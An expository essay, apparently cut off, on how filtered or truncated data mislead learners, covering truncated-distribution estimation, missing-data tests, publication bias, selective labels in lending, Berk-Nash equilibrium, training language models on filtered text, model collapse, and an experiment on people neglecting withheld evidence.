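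In its basic form, their method tries many candidate populations. For each, it looks for the set in the family that contains all the observed cases but as little of the candidate population as possible. Each candidate and its set together predict a distribution of observed cases, and the method keeps the pair that fits best. For the faulty sensor, a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 with a cut at −1 would fit well. A mean of 0.29 and a variance of 0.63 with no cut would fit worse, because it would predict readings below −1 and there are none.

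The number of cases needed depends on how complicated the family of sets is. The usual measure is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that sets in the family can split into inside and outside in every possible way. Intervals have a VC dimension of 2, because any interval that contains the outer two of three points on a line also contains the middle one.

To estimate a population with n features to within a total variation distance of δ, the method needs about n²/δ² + V/δ cases, where V is the VC dimension. The first term is the number of cases needed without a filter. With 10 features and a δ of 0.1, it is 10,000. If the filter is a box with sides parallel to the axes, V is 20, so the second term adds only 200. Both figures leave out constant and logarithmic factors, and the method needs more cases if the filter passes only a small share of the population.

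The advantage disappears when the filter is complicated. The paper describes a family of sets for which no method can estimate the mean to within one standard deviation using fewer than about 2^(n/2) cases, where n is the number of features. For 40 features, that is roughly a million cases.

Trying every candidate also takes far too long in practice, so later work has focused on speed and other populations. *Efficient Statistics With Unknown Truncation, Polynomial Time Algorithms, Beyond Gaussians* (2024) covers exponential families, a broad class that includes the normal distribution. *Fast algorithms for learning a Gaussian under halfspace truncation* (2026) gives a faster method for when the filter keeps only the data on one side of a flat boundary.

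If the population is not normal, the basic method can detect a filter that isn't there. Suppose someone records the size of each measurement error but not its sign. If the errors are normal with mean 0, their sizes have exactly the distribution of a normal population with its lower half cut off. The learner would conclude that a filter had hidden half the cases, although none are missing. The method can also miss a filter that passes some cases with probabilities between 0 and 1, such as the smooth filter.

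### An approximate reference sample

Sometimes a learner has no formula for the population but has examples from a similar one. For instance, a reader of restaurant reviews might have a survey of diners at similar restaurants. According to *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025), such a reference sample can reveal truncation even if it doesn't match the population exactly.

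The main condition, called *smoothness*, is that anything common in the population must also be reasonably common in the reference. A reference that is half genuine and half irrelevant material meets this condition, because no kind of case can be more than twice as common in the population as in the reference.

The method looks for a region, from some simple family, that contains nearly all the observed cases and as few of the reference cases as possible. It repeats the search on parts of the data where the first answer may be unreliable, and keeps only the area that all the resulting regions share. If a large part of the population lies outside this final region, a filter has probably removed it.

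But smoothness still allows the reference to contain cases that the population lacks. If the survey includes diners at fast-food chains and the restaurant never serves such people, their absence from its reviews is not evidence of a filter. To treat a gap as evidence, the learner must also know that the reference contains little that the population doesn't. And if the reference went through the same filter as the data, comparing the two won't reveal the filter.

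This flexibility requires more data, because the method has to learn the filter's shape to detect it. *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (2026) speeds up the learning step when the reference is a standard normal distribution. The table leaves out constant factors and, except in the first row, treats the hidden share as fixed.

| Knowledge of the population | Filters considered | Cases needed for detection |
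|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | Convex sets | Between n/ε and n/ε² |
| Independent features with a known, shared distribution | Scores of degree d | n^(d/2) |
| Reference sample only | Scores of degree d | n^d |
| Reference sample from a normal population | Convex sets | About n^√n |
| Exact | Any set at all | No fixed number is enough |

### Knowing what caused the blanks

When the filter leaves blanks, a learner can use knowledge about what causes them instead of knowledge about the population. Mohan and Pearl's check can refute some assumptions about those causes by comparing the blanks in one variable with the recorded values of another.

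Suppose a school asks students about their weight and how much they exercise, and some answers to each question are blank. If the blanks depend only on age, then among students of the same age who reported their weight, those who skipped the exercise question should be no heavier than those who answered it. Suppose 400 students of one age answered both questions and 30% of them are obese, while 200 reported only their weight and 45% of them are obese. The difference is about 3.6 standard errors, so the blanks almost certainly depend on something besides age.

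Even when obese students hide their weight, a sample can pass both this check and the reverse one, which compares the exercise habits of students who did and didn't report their weight. This happens if weight is unrelated to exercise and doesn't affect whether students answer the exercise question. The check can also raise a false alarm if the school records age too coarsely. In a group aged 10 to 13, for example, the older students may be both heavier and more likely to skip questions.

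Some assumptions about missing data can be tested only after correcting for a distortion in the observed data. Nabi and Bhattacharya (2022), in *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models*, describe a medical database with gaps in its records of smoking and bronchitis. To check whether the gaps in the smoking records are unrelated to bronchitis, an analyst could compare bronchitis rates between tested patients with and without a smoking record. But doctors may be more likely to order the test for patients they know smoke, which would distort the comparison.

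Suppose that half of 2,000 patients smoke, that 40% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have bronchitis, and that a random half of each group has a smoking record:

| | Patients | Tested | Bronchitis found | Bronchitis after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as smokers | 500 | 400 | 160 | 200 |
| Recorded as non-smokers | 500 | 100 | 10 | 50 |
| No smoking record | 1,000 | 500 | 125 | 250 |

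Among tested patients, the bronchitis rate is 34% for those with a smoking record and 25% for those without, although the gaps are random. The correction divides the number of bronchitis cases in each row by the share of patients tested. Both rates are then 25%, as they should be if the gaps have nothing to do with bronchitis. If the rates still differed, the data would refute that assumption.

The correction assumes that doctors use only the smoking record to decide whom to test. If they also test patients who cough, the corrected rates can differ even when the gaps in the smoking records are random. Whatever the correction, testing whether a value affects its own chance of being missing requires further assumptions.

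One such assumption is that the data include an *instrument*. In missing-data problems, this is a recorded variable that is related to the hidden value but has no influence of its own on whether that value is missing. Suppose that the school knows which students have an obese parent, and that this affects a student's weight but not, for students of a given weight, their willingness to report it:

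| | Obese parent | No obese parent |
|---|---|---|
| All students | 500 | 500 |
| Reports from obese students | 80 | 40 |
| Reports from other students | 240 | 320 |
| Blanks | 180 | 140 |

Of the 680 students who reported their weight, 120 are obese, or 18%. This is the right estimate for all students if the blanks are random. Using parental obesity as an instrument gives a different estimate. Two thirds of the obese students who reported have an obese parent, compared with three sevenths of the non-obese students who reported. If reporting depends only on a student's own weight, these fractions also hold for the students who left a blank. Half of all students have an obese parent, and the weighted average of the two fractions is a half only if 30% of students are obese. Mohan and Pearl describe the same calculation for income, with work experience as the instrument.

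Duan, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Missing at Random or Not*, turn this kind of disagreement into a formal test. They compare two estimates, one that is correct only if whether a value is missing doesn't depend on the value itself, and one that is correct either way. A large difference between them is evidence that it does depend on the value. They applied the test to self-reported weights from participants in a weight-loss programme.

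If the instrument directly affects which answers are blank, the test can report a filter even when the blanks don't depend on the hidden value. The numbers in the table would be the same if obese parents discouraged their children from answering, whatever the child's weight. The true obesity rate would then be 18%, and no child's weight would be missing because of what it was. If the instrument is barely related to the hidden value, the second estimate is so imprecise that the test will usually miss a real filter.

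### The pile-up of significant results

For example, someone who reads only published studies sees a filtered sample if journals and researchers prefer statistically significant results. By convention, a result is significant if its *z-statistic*, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, is above 1.96 or below −1.96. When there is no effect, this happens 5% of the time.

Without knowing how large the true effects are, the reader can't predict the exact shape of the unfiltered distribution of z-statistics, but can expect it to be smooth. *Z-Curve Plot* (2025) explains that each z-statistic is roughly a true value plus normal noise, so the distribution over many studies is a smooth blend of bell curves. A sudden jump at exactly 1.96 therefore suggests that someone has selected or altered the results. In the paper's simulation, a biased publication process let through 182 of 300 studies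 and left a clear jump.

The *caliper test* counts the results in a narrow window on each side of the threshold. If the curve is smooth, the two counts should be about equal. *Analysis of indications for selectively missing results in comparative registry-based studies* found 13 medical results with a z-statistic between 1.76 and 2.16, two below 1.96 and 11 above. A fair coin tossed 13 times gives two heads or fewer in 1.1% of cases. With fewer results, the test is almost useless. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026) had only three estimates within 0.1 of the threshold. Even if all three had been on the significant side, that would happen by chance one time in eight.

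Jerke, Velicu and colleagues (2025), in *Publication bias in the social sciences since 1959*, collected 12,340 test statistics from 571 papers in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* between 1959 and 2018. They followed the distribution curve of these statistics up to the significance threshold from each side and compared the two heights, rather than counting results in a window. This allows for a curve that is already rising or falling. They had expected the bias to come from growing pressure to publish, but they also found it in papers from decades ago. Over time, the jump in the curve moved from the 10% significance level, where z is about 1.64, to the 5% level.

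Medical research shows a similar pattern. *Examination of CIs in health and medical journals from 1976 to 2019* extracted more than 968,000 confidence intervals from abstracts and found a sudden change in their distribution at the threshold for statistical significance. The change seemed somewhat sharper in abstracts than in full papers, which suggests that authors filter their results again when choosing what to put in the abstract.

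These tests work only if the filter acts at a threshold the reader knows about. If journals became gradually more willing to publish as z increased, there would be no jump to find. The assumption of smoothness can also fail because papers often round their numbers. An effect of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01 gives a z-statistic of exactly 2, just above the threshold, and enough rounded results like this can create a pile-up without any selection.

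Other methods use the whole distribution of p-values. Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich (2019), in *Detecting p-hacking*, give conditions under which smaller p-values must be at least as common as larger ones if researchers have not adjusted their analyses to get significant results. A rise in frequency just below 0.05 is therefore suspicious only if the tests that produced the p-values meet those conditions.

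Another method compares the share of significant results with the share that studies of that size should produce. *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (2026) points out that the expected share is usually calculated from the published results themselves. If selection has inflated the published effects, the studies look more powerful than they were, which raises the expected share. A high share of significant results then looks normal, and the test may fail to detect the filter.

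A jump also doesn't show who caused it. In *Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias*, Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues examined papers as first submitted to a journal and found that the results already bunched at the significance threshold. Editors were more likely to reject marginally significant papers without review, while reviewers favoured significant results. Peer review as a whole made little difference to the distribution. de Gendre and Salamanca repeated the analysis and reached similar conclusions. Much of the selection or adjustment therefore happened before submission, which nobody could have learned from the published results alone.

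## How predictions can be accurate while beliefs are wrong

A learner that cannot detect a filter may still predict the cases that pass through it very well. This accuracy is little evidence about the cases the learner never receives, because training measures error only on the cases that arrive.

### Seen and unseen error

Let L(x) be a model's error on cases of kind x, such as the share of them it gets wrong. Training adjusts the model to reduce its average error over the observed distribution:

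E_q = the sum of q(x)L(x) over all kinds of case

If the filter never passes a kind of case, s(x) is zero for those cases, so q(x) is zero too. The term q(x)L(x) is then zero whatever L(x) is, so the model's accuracy on these cases doesn't affect its training score.

A belief about the world is accurate only if the error is low over the whole population. As before, the population splits into the cases that get through and the hidden cases, p(x) = Zq(x) + (1 − Z)r(x). Multiplying both sides by L(x) and adding up gives

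E_p = Z E_q + (1 − Z) E_r

The first term is the part of the error from seen cases, and the second is the part from unseen cases. Training reduces E_q. It affects E_r only indirectly, when something the model learns from seen cases also holds for unseen ones.

Suppose a filter passes 20% of cases and a model gets 5% of those wrong. These errors amount to 1% of all cases (0.2 × 0.05). Errors on the cases the filter removes could add anywhere from 0% to 80%, so the model's error rate over the whole population is between 1% and 81%. If further training made the model perfect on the cases it receives, that rate could still be anywhere from 0% to 80%.

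Engineers usually check a model on test data kept out of training. This catches a model that has only memorised its examples. But if the test data came through the same filter, the check only measures E_q again.

Cases that the filter rarely passes still count in training, but too little. In the restaurant example, 60% of diners found the meal acceptable but wrote only 15% of the reviews. A model's errors about these diners therefore carry a quarter of the weight they would have in an unfiltered sample.

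### The lender's mistake

Suppose a lender believes that 40% of applicants with irregular incomes would default on a loan, but the true figure is 10%. A $100 loan earns $10 if the borrower repays and loses $50 if not, so lending is worthwhile only if the chance of default is below one in six.

| | Regular income | Irregular income |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 700 | 300 |
| Default rate the lender believes | 5% | 40% |
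| True default rate | 5% | 10% |
| Decision | Approve all | Reject all |
| Defaults the lender predicts among approved loans | 35 | No loans |
| Average number of defaults | 35 | No loans |

The lender predicts 35 defaults and gets about 35. Its forecasts are accurate and well calibrated for everyone it approves. But it expects to lose $14 on each loan to someone with an irregular income, when it would make $4. If L is the gap between the believed and true default rates, the seen part of the error is zero and the unseen part is 0.3 × 30, or nine percentage points.

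More lending won't correct this. After ten such rounds the lender has 7,000 loans and a very precise estimate for people with regular incomes, but it still has no evidence about the others.

The opposite mistake would not last. If the lender believed that only 2% of applicants with irregular incomes would default, it would approve all 300, expect six defaults and see about 30. But if it believes the default rate is above one in six, it makes no loans to these applicants, so it gets no repayment data that could correct the belief, however wrong it is.

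*Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes how a lending algorithm can get stuck in this way. Because it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, its losses relative to the best policy grow without limit. In the example, the lender gives up $1,200 of profit for every 1,000 applicants, a loss that never appears in its accounts.

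Their remedy is to build in optimism. The algorithm adds new applicants to its data as if they had repaid, retrains, and uses the resulting model to choose whom to approve. The lender could also approve a few rejected applicants at random. Either way, the lender has to make some loans that it would refuse based on its current beliefs.

### Selective labels

Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, in which a decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) traces the term to a 2017 study of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other examples from medical testing, child welfare, hiring, policing and wildlife conservation. For example, a doctor who doesn't order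 a test doesn't see its result.

The lender has some advantages over a reader of restaurant reviews. It designed the filter, so it knows s(x) exactly, and it has an application form from everyone it rejected. But the usual way to undo a known filter is to divide by s(x), which is impossible when s(x) is zero. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for selection often fail on selective labels even if the decision-makers used only recorded information.

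One proposal is to use cases on which human experts decide consistently. This can fill some of the gaps if the experts have good reasons for their decisions. But if every loan officer shares the same false belief about irregular incomes, their agreement would only reinforce it.

An analyst could instead extrapolate from the approved applicants. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) takes this approach, after noting that a model's average error over all applicants is not identifiable without further assumptions. In the example, a model that ignored the type of income would predict a 5% default rate for the rejected group. That is closer to the truth than 40% but still wrong, and the analyst could not tell from the approved loans which figure is better.

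The same gap affects tests of a finished model. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, researchers have found that testing credit models on approved applicants gives a misleading picture of their accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

Regular retraining can make the problem worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove this with an example in which every applicant would repay. One applicant in ten belongs to group A and the rest to group B. The model has one parameter, θ, which cannot be negative. Raising θ increases the predicted chance of repayment for group A and lowers it for group B by the same amount.

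At θ = 0, the model predicts that everyone has a 50% chance of repaying. This is the best such a limited model can do for the population as a whole, and under the lender's rule everyone gets a loan. The lender then sees everyone's outcome, so retraining leaves θ at 0.

If θ starts even slightly above 0, the lender approves only group A. They all repay, so retraining raises θ to the highest value allowed, and further retraining leaves it there. If that value is 5, the model gives group A a 99.3% chance of repaying and group B a 0.7% chance. Its forecasts are almost perfect for approved applicants but almost as wrong as possible for the other 90% of the population.

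Valdrighi and colleagues suggest taking a range known to contain rejected applicants' true chance of repaying, and training against the worst case within it. For a common type of model, they show that the error in one round of retraining is at most proportional to the share of applicants rejected times the average width of this range.

The lender in the earlier example rejects 30% of applicants. If it knows nothing about them, their default rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and the product of the rejected share and the width of that range is 0.30. If another bank's records showed that between 5% and 20% of such people default, the product would fall to 0.045. The method can use this information, but the lender can't get it from its own approved loans.

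### Beliefs that produce their own evidence

The lender's belief leads to a decision, the decision determines the data, and the data are consistent with the belief. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) gives a general definition of such a state that covers agents with a *misspecified model*, a set of hypotheses that doesn't include the true one.

Let σ(a) be the share of the time that an agent takes action a. Let D(a, θ) measure how badly hypothesis θ predicts the outcomes of that action. The paper uses the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which is zero if the hypothesis gives exactly the right probabilities and grows as they get worse. The overall misfit of a hypothesis is

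K(σ, θ) = the sum of σ(a)D(a, θ) over all actions

The agent is in a *Berk-Nash equilibrium* if two conditions hold:

- Every action it takes is the best one available, given its beliefs.
- It believes only in hypotheses that have the lowest K among those it considers.

The second condition requires only the best fit available, so the belief need not be true or even fit well. Esponda and Pouzo prove that at least one such equilibrium exists whenever the numbers of players, actions and outcomes are finite. The behaviour of agents who learn by Bayes' rule may never settle down, but they also prove that if it does, it settles at one of these equilibria.

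The weight σ(a) filters the agent's evidence according to how often the agent takes each action. If a lender never lends to people with irregular incomes, that action has zero weight, so wrong predictions about those loans add nothing to K, the weighted measure of misfit. The hypothesis that 40% of these people would default therefore fits the lender's data as well as the true rate does.

One of the paper's examples shows a subtler error, which occurs even though the agent takes every action and sees every outcome. An instructor watches a student perform, then praises or criticises them and watches a second performance. The feedback has no effect, because each performance is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

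The instructor doesn't realise this. They believe that the second performance equals the first, plus an effect of the feedback, plus luck. They want the second performance to be good, but misleading feedback harms their reputation. Suppose that criticising an above-average performance lowers their reputation by twice the performance's distance from the average.

At first the instructor gives honest feedback, praising performances above 0 and criticising those below. The praised performances average 0.80 and the criticised ones −0.80, but the next performance averages 0 in both cases. Praise therefore seems to lower scores by 0.80, and criticism seems to raise them by 0.80.

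Criticism therefore looks better than praise by 1.60, which makes it seem worth criticising any performance up to 0.80. But the new rule changes which students receive each kind of feedback, and so changes the data. If the instructor re-estimates the effects from fresh data each time, the process continues as follows:

| Praise only above | Average change after criticism | Average change after praise | Next cut-off |
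|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.80 | −0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | +0.37 | −1.37 | 0.87 |
| 0.87 | +0.34 | −1.42 | 0.88 |
| 0.88 | +0.33 | −1.43 | 0.88 |

The last row shows the Berk-Nash equilibrium, in which the instructor criticises 81% of students, including many who did well. The instructor's forecast of the average change is exactly right both for the students they criticise and for those they praise. But their explanation is false, and because of it they mislead students for no benefit.

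### When a poor fit looks like bad luck

Unlike the lender's error, which leaves no trace in the data, the instructor's error shows up in individual forecasts. The instructor expects a criticised student who scored −2 to score −1.67 next time, and one who scored 0.8 to score 1.13, but either student's next score will average 0. These errors cancel out across all the criticised students, so the average forecast is correct even though the individual forecasts are worse than they should be. The instructor expects the forecast errors to have a variance of 1, but for criticised students it is about 1.6.

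The instructor could correct the mistake without new data. Esponda and Pouzo point out that an instructor who considered that the second performance might depend only partly on the first, or not at all, would learn the truth. The lender, however, needs to make new loans, because it cannot learn from its existing loans how the rejected applicants would have behaved, whatever hypotheses it considers.

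Bayesian updating only compares hypotheses with one another, so it doesn't automatically reveal when they all fit poorly. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) gives an example that amounts to a biased coin that lands heads two thirds of the time. The learner considers only two possible probabilities of heads, 80% and 50%. In the long run, the learner becomes certain of 80%, which is slightly closer to the truth by Kullback-Leibler divergence.

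Suppose the coin lands heads exactly 2,000 times in 3,000 tosses. This is about 18 standard deviations from what either hypothesis (50% or 80% heads) predicts, so both fit the data very badly. Yet Bayes' rule favours 80% over 50% by about 20 billion to one, and a learner that looked only at its final probabilities would be extremely confident in 80%. The result that beliefs converge on the closest available hypothesis goes back to Robert Berk in 1966, and Berk-Nash equilibrium is partly named after him.

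The misfit can persist even when the agent keeps testing the relevant action. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a monopolist can charge a price of 2 or 10. It knows that sales fall as the price rises, but it only considers demand curves that are too flat. In equilibrium it charges 2 in 35 of every 36 periods and 10 in the remaining one:

| Price | Average sales it believes | True average sales | Revenue it believes | True revenue |
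|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3 | 34 | 66.7 | 68 |
| 10 | 6.7 | 2 | 66.7 | 20 |

The monopolist thinks the two prices are equally profitable, although one earns more than three times as much as the other. When it charges 10, sales average 4.7 below its forecast. It expects sales to vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1, so a shortfall that large should happen less than twice in a million periods.

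The agent's beliefs don't change because any demand curve it considers that would fit better at a price of 10 would fit worse at 2, where almost all of its data come from. An agent that checked its errors at each price separately would soon see that something was wrong, but it would have to be willing to question its whole set of hypotheses.

A filter can produce the same kind of misfit. If a learner receives data from the faulty sensor that discards readings below −1, but considers only unfiltered normal populations, it will settle on the wrong mean and variance and grow more certain of them as it receives more readings. The missing low readings count against every hypothesis it has, so updating by Bayes' rule won't lead it to suspect a filter. Even a learner with the right hypothesis can fail if it doesn't attend to the data that support that hypothesis.

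### Language models with a subject removed

With language models, researchers can measure seen and unseen error separately by training one model on filtered text and another on unfiltered text, then comparing them.

O'Brien and colleagues used a filter to remove text related to dangerous biology. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), each on 550 billion *tokens* (words or fragments of words). The stricter filter removed any document containing two or more terms from a blocklist. The researchers repeated some of the remaining text when training the filtered models, to keep the amount of training equal.

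The researchers measured the targeted knowledge with multiple-choice questions about biology that could be relevant to weapons. Many of these were too easy to guess, since always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%. The researchers removed those that other models could answer without seeing the question text, which left 868. They also made a harder version with 1,076 questions, in which the model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models scored at about chance on this version.

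The filter did no measurable harm to general ability, which was tested with 53 subjects from a broad exam called MMLU and with tests of common sense and reading comprehension. Four MMLU subjects related to biology were excluded.

The filtered models lacked the knowledge but could still use it when it was provided. They did well on another set of biology questions when each came with a passage containing the answer.

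*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) describes a similar experiment with the programming language Rust. Marosi and Antal trained a 7-billion-parameter model on web text from which they had removed all but 3% of the Rust. They compared it with an unfiltered model at a point where the two predicted other text equally well.

The researchers tested knowledge of Rust by measuring how often a model's top prediction was right for terms that require knowing the language. The filtered model scored 0.517 and the unfiltered model 0.764. The researchers also gave both models 212 programming tasks and sampled ten answers to each. Of the filtered model's programs, 18% compiled, compared with 45% of the unfiltered model's.

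Rust makes up about 0.22% of the unfiltered text. If the filtered model's prediction error on Rust were twice as high as on everything else, its average error over unfiltered text would rise by only about 0.22%. A serious gap in a small subject can therefore barely change even an average over the whole population, and finding this one required a test on Rust specifically.

The researchers then continued training the filtered model on unfiltered text. It closed half the gap in accuracy after 9.4 million tokens, while the unfiltered model had needed 450 million to reach the same level from scratch. Only about 21,000 of the 9.4 million tokens were Rust.

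This makes the recovery sound easier than it was, because the filtered model had already trained on about 259,000 tokens of Rust that the filter missed. Including those tokens, it had trained on 28% as much Rust as the unfiltered model had at the same accuracy. The result also comes from a single training run at this size. Even so, the model learned quickly once the missing text returned. Marosi and Antal measured how well it predicted and wrote Rust. Neither they nor O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model detected the gap in its training data.

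O'Brien and colleagues found their gap much harder to close. Their filtered models resisted retraining on about 300 million tokens of the missing kind of biology. Marosi and Antal note that this was only 0.055% of the original training data, while they continued training for up to 13%. This difference in the amount of training can't be the whole explanation, since the Rust model had recovered half of its lost accuracy after far fewer tokens. The two studies also differ in subject, in how they measured knowledge and in how much of the missing material got through the filter, so they don't give a general rule for how long a gap lasts.

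### What a model does with cases it never trained on

Training doesn't directly limit the unseen error, but that error isn't always large. Marosi and Antal also trained models to predict moves in chess games that contained no checks. At the first check in a new game, the models' top choice among the legal replies matched the move actually played in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for normally trained models. Much of what makes a move good in ordinary positions also applies in check.

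But this measure ignores illegal moves, and other tests showed a larger gap. In one, researchers showed a model positions with a check but never trained it on how to reply. The model gave 48% of its probability to moves that would have been legal if the king had not been in check, while a normally trained model gave them 2%. It had applied a rule that worked almost everywhere in its training to replies to check, the one situation where the rule fails.

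The deficit also grew as the models improved at everything else. Over one stretch of training, the ratio of a normally trained model's odds of a legal reply to those of a model that never trained on such replies rose about fourfold. Better predictions on ordinary positions therefore did not indicate that the models were catching up on the missing skill.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found a similar pattern when they filtered medical text out of the training data. Their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored near chance on two medical exams but showed no noticeable loss in subjects outside biology and medicine. With the most thorough filter, the largest model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

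When asked common health questions, these models often gave irrelevant or repetitive answers. Some answers were fluent but false. One model linked dry lips to cancer and heart disease, and another described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Fluent false answers are more dangerous because they look much like good ones to someone who doesn't know the subject.

The gap in the training data did leave a trace in the models' internal states. Rathi and Radford trained a simple classifier on those states to tell medical from non-medical tokens. It worked nearly as well for models trained on filtered data as for models trained on unfiltered data, and the difference was smaller for larger models. The researchers suggest that the models' internal states distinguish material they were trained on from material they weren't.

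That trace was useful for changing behaviour. After the researchers gave the models examples of refusing medical questions, the model with the most thorough filter refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but didn't noticeably refuse more ordinary questions.

Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about whether a model can detect filtering from the inside. The researchers supplied the labels and the examples of refusals, so the model didn't discover the category by itself. The filter also replaced each medical token with a placeholder, which marked where text was missing. A model trained with whole documents removed had no such marks, and after the same refusal training it refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

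### Training on a model's own output

A filter can also arise without anyone choosing to remove anything. If a model learns from text an earlier model wrote, its training data contains only what the earlier model happened to produce. Researchers call the resulting decline *model collapse*.

Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, analyse a simple case in which each model learns token frequencies from a sample, then generates the sample used to train the next model. If a token has a true frequency of 1%, a sample of 100 tokens drawn at the true frequencies has a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of not containing it. A model trained on a sample without the token gives it a probability of zero, so the token can't appear in any later sample.

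Each generation matches its own sample exactly, so its training error is as low as it can be. But diversity, measured as the chance that two tokens drawn from the model are different, is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/n each generation, where n is the sample size. With samples of 100, about 37% of the original diversity remains after 100 generations. Eventually the model produces the same token forever. A token that started with a frequency of 1% has a 1% chance of being the one that survives.

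Seddik and colleagues show that if every generation also trains on the original data, the model does not on average collapse to a single token. However, their analysis guarantees that the model stays close to the first generation only if the amount of generated text is very small compared with the real text.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the most alarming predictions unrealistically assume that each new model trains only on its predecessor's output. In practice, generated text accumulates alongside human text instead of replacing it. Other researchers have shown that under these conditions the average error on real data need not grow without limit, even if the share of human text keeps falling.

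Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight different definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, so the same result can count as collapse in one paper but not in another. They also point out that in the simple version, complete collapse takes longer with more data. With as much text as people have written, collapse would take trillions of generations to notice.

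They do, however, expect models to lose some rare cases even when real data remain, though they say it is unclear how many or how quickly. A stable average error would not rule this out, since rare cases contribute little to the average.

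## When people and language models notice what is missing

The lender that turned away applicants with irregular incomes had no repayment data it could use to correct its mistake. In other cases the learner has enough information to account for a filter, sometimes including the filter's exact rule. Even then, people and language models often treat what they can see as if it were everything.

### The clever arguer

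Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, imagines a clever arguer whose job is to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The arguer can say only true things but can choose which ones. For example, the arguer might mention that the box has a blue stamp, which boxes with diamonds are more likely to have. If the buyer treats each fact as if they had come across it by chance, an arguer with enough facts to choose from can make them believe anything.

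The buyer should instead ask how likely the arguer would be to say this if the box were empty, and how likely if it weren't. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a coin that lands heads either two thirds of the time or one third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone tosses it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses were heads. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads and each tail halves them, so the right conclusion depends on the speaker's rule:

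| Speaker's rule | What the listener can infer | Odds that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|---|
| Report tosses 4, 6 and 9, whatever they are | Three heads and seven unknown tosses | 8 to 1 |
| Report every head and no tails | Three heads and seven tails | 1 to 16 |
| Report tosses 4, 6 and 9 only if all ten tosses together make it over 98% certain that the coin favours heads | At least eight heads | About 100 to 1 |

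Under the second rule, each reported head, taken alone, is evidence that the coin is biased towards heads, but the whole report is evidence against that bias because the speaker found only three heads to report. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* makes the same point about arguments. A weak argument for a claim can be a reason to believe the claim less if the speaker would have used a stronger argument had one existed.

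Yudkowsky also warns against the opposite mistake of dismissing any unwelcome argument because someone selected it. A person who already knows the best arguments for their own view has no reason to assume that the other side is hiding more arguments for that view.

In practice the listener rarely knows the speaker's rule. A rule for reporting ten coin tosses has to specify which tosses to reveal for each of the 1,024 possible sequences, and the number of such rules has more than 3,000 digits. In the LessWrong post *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020), Abram Demski argues that a full Bayesian treatment can be out of reach even if one of the listener's hypotheses describes the speaker perfectly. A speaker's reason for saying one thing can depend on what they plan to say later, so in the worst case the listener would have to know everything the speaker will ever say before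 deciding how much weight to give the first sentence.

### An experiment with a known filter

Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, removed this difficulty by telling people the rule. Each task in the experiment, at the University of Bonn, had four steps:

1. A computer draws six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. The same number can come up more than once. The participant's job is to estimate the average of the six.
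2. The participant sees one of the draws and guesses whether the average is above or below 100.
3. A computerised source shows every remaining draw that is on the same side of 100 as the guess. If there are fewer than three, it adds random draws from the other side to make three. It withholds the rest.
4. The participant estimates the average. The payment falls with the square of the error, and an estimate more than about 9.5 points off earns nothing.

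Participants had to answer questions about these rules correctly before they could start.

Suppose the first draw is 130, the participant guesses "above 100", and the source then shows 110, 150 and 110. The four visible draws average 125. But two draws are missing, and both must be below 100, because the source would have shown them otherwise. The possible low numbers are 50, 70 and 90, so each missing draw is 70 on average. The best estimate is therefore (130 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70)/6, or 106.7.

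Enke compared 74 people who did this task with 38 who also saw a rough version of the withheld draws. In the rough version, 70 stood for any low number and 130 for any high one. Both groups had the same information, but only the first had to work out part of it. The second group's estimates were close to correct. In one task, the best estimate was 110 and the visible draws averaged 130. The median estimate was 120 in the first group, which saw only four draws, and 110 in the second, which saw all six.

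To combine the tasks, Enke placed each estimate on a scale of neglect, where 0 is the correct estimate and 1 is the average of the visible draws. In the worked example, an estimate of 115.8 would score 0.5. The filter raised neglect by 0.4 to 0.6, depending on the analysis, and cut expected earnings from €10.32 to €6.33.

These averages combine two different ways of answering. For 60% of participants across the filtered group and two similar groups, the most common response was either exactly correct or exactly the average of what they could see. Only 53% used the same method in at least three of their eight tasks, and 87% of these either corrected fully or not at all, so few people consistently made a partial correction. The less consistent participants also leaned towards neglect, with a median score of 0.40.

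One of the similar groups first did six extra practice tasks and learned the true average after each round, but showed no less neglect afterwards.

### Why people ignored the hidden draws

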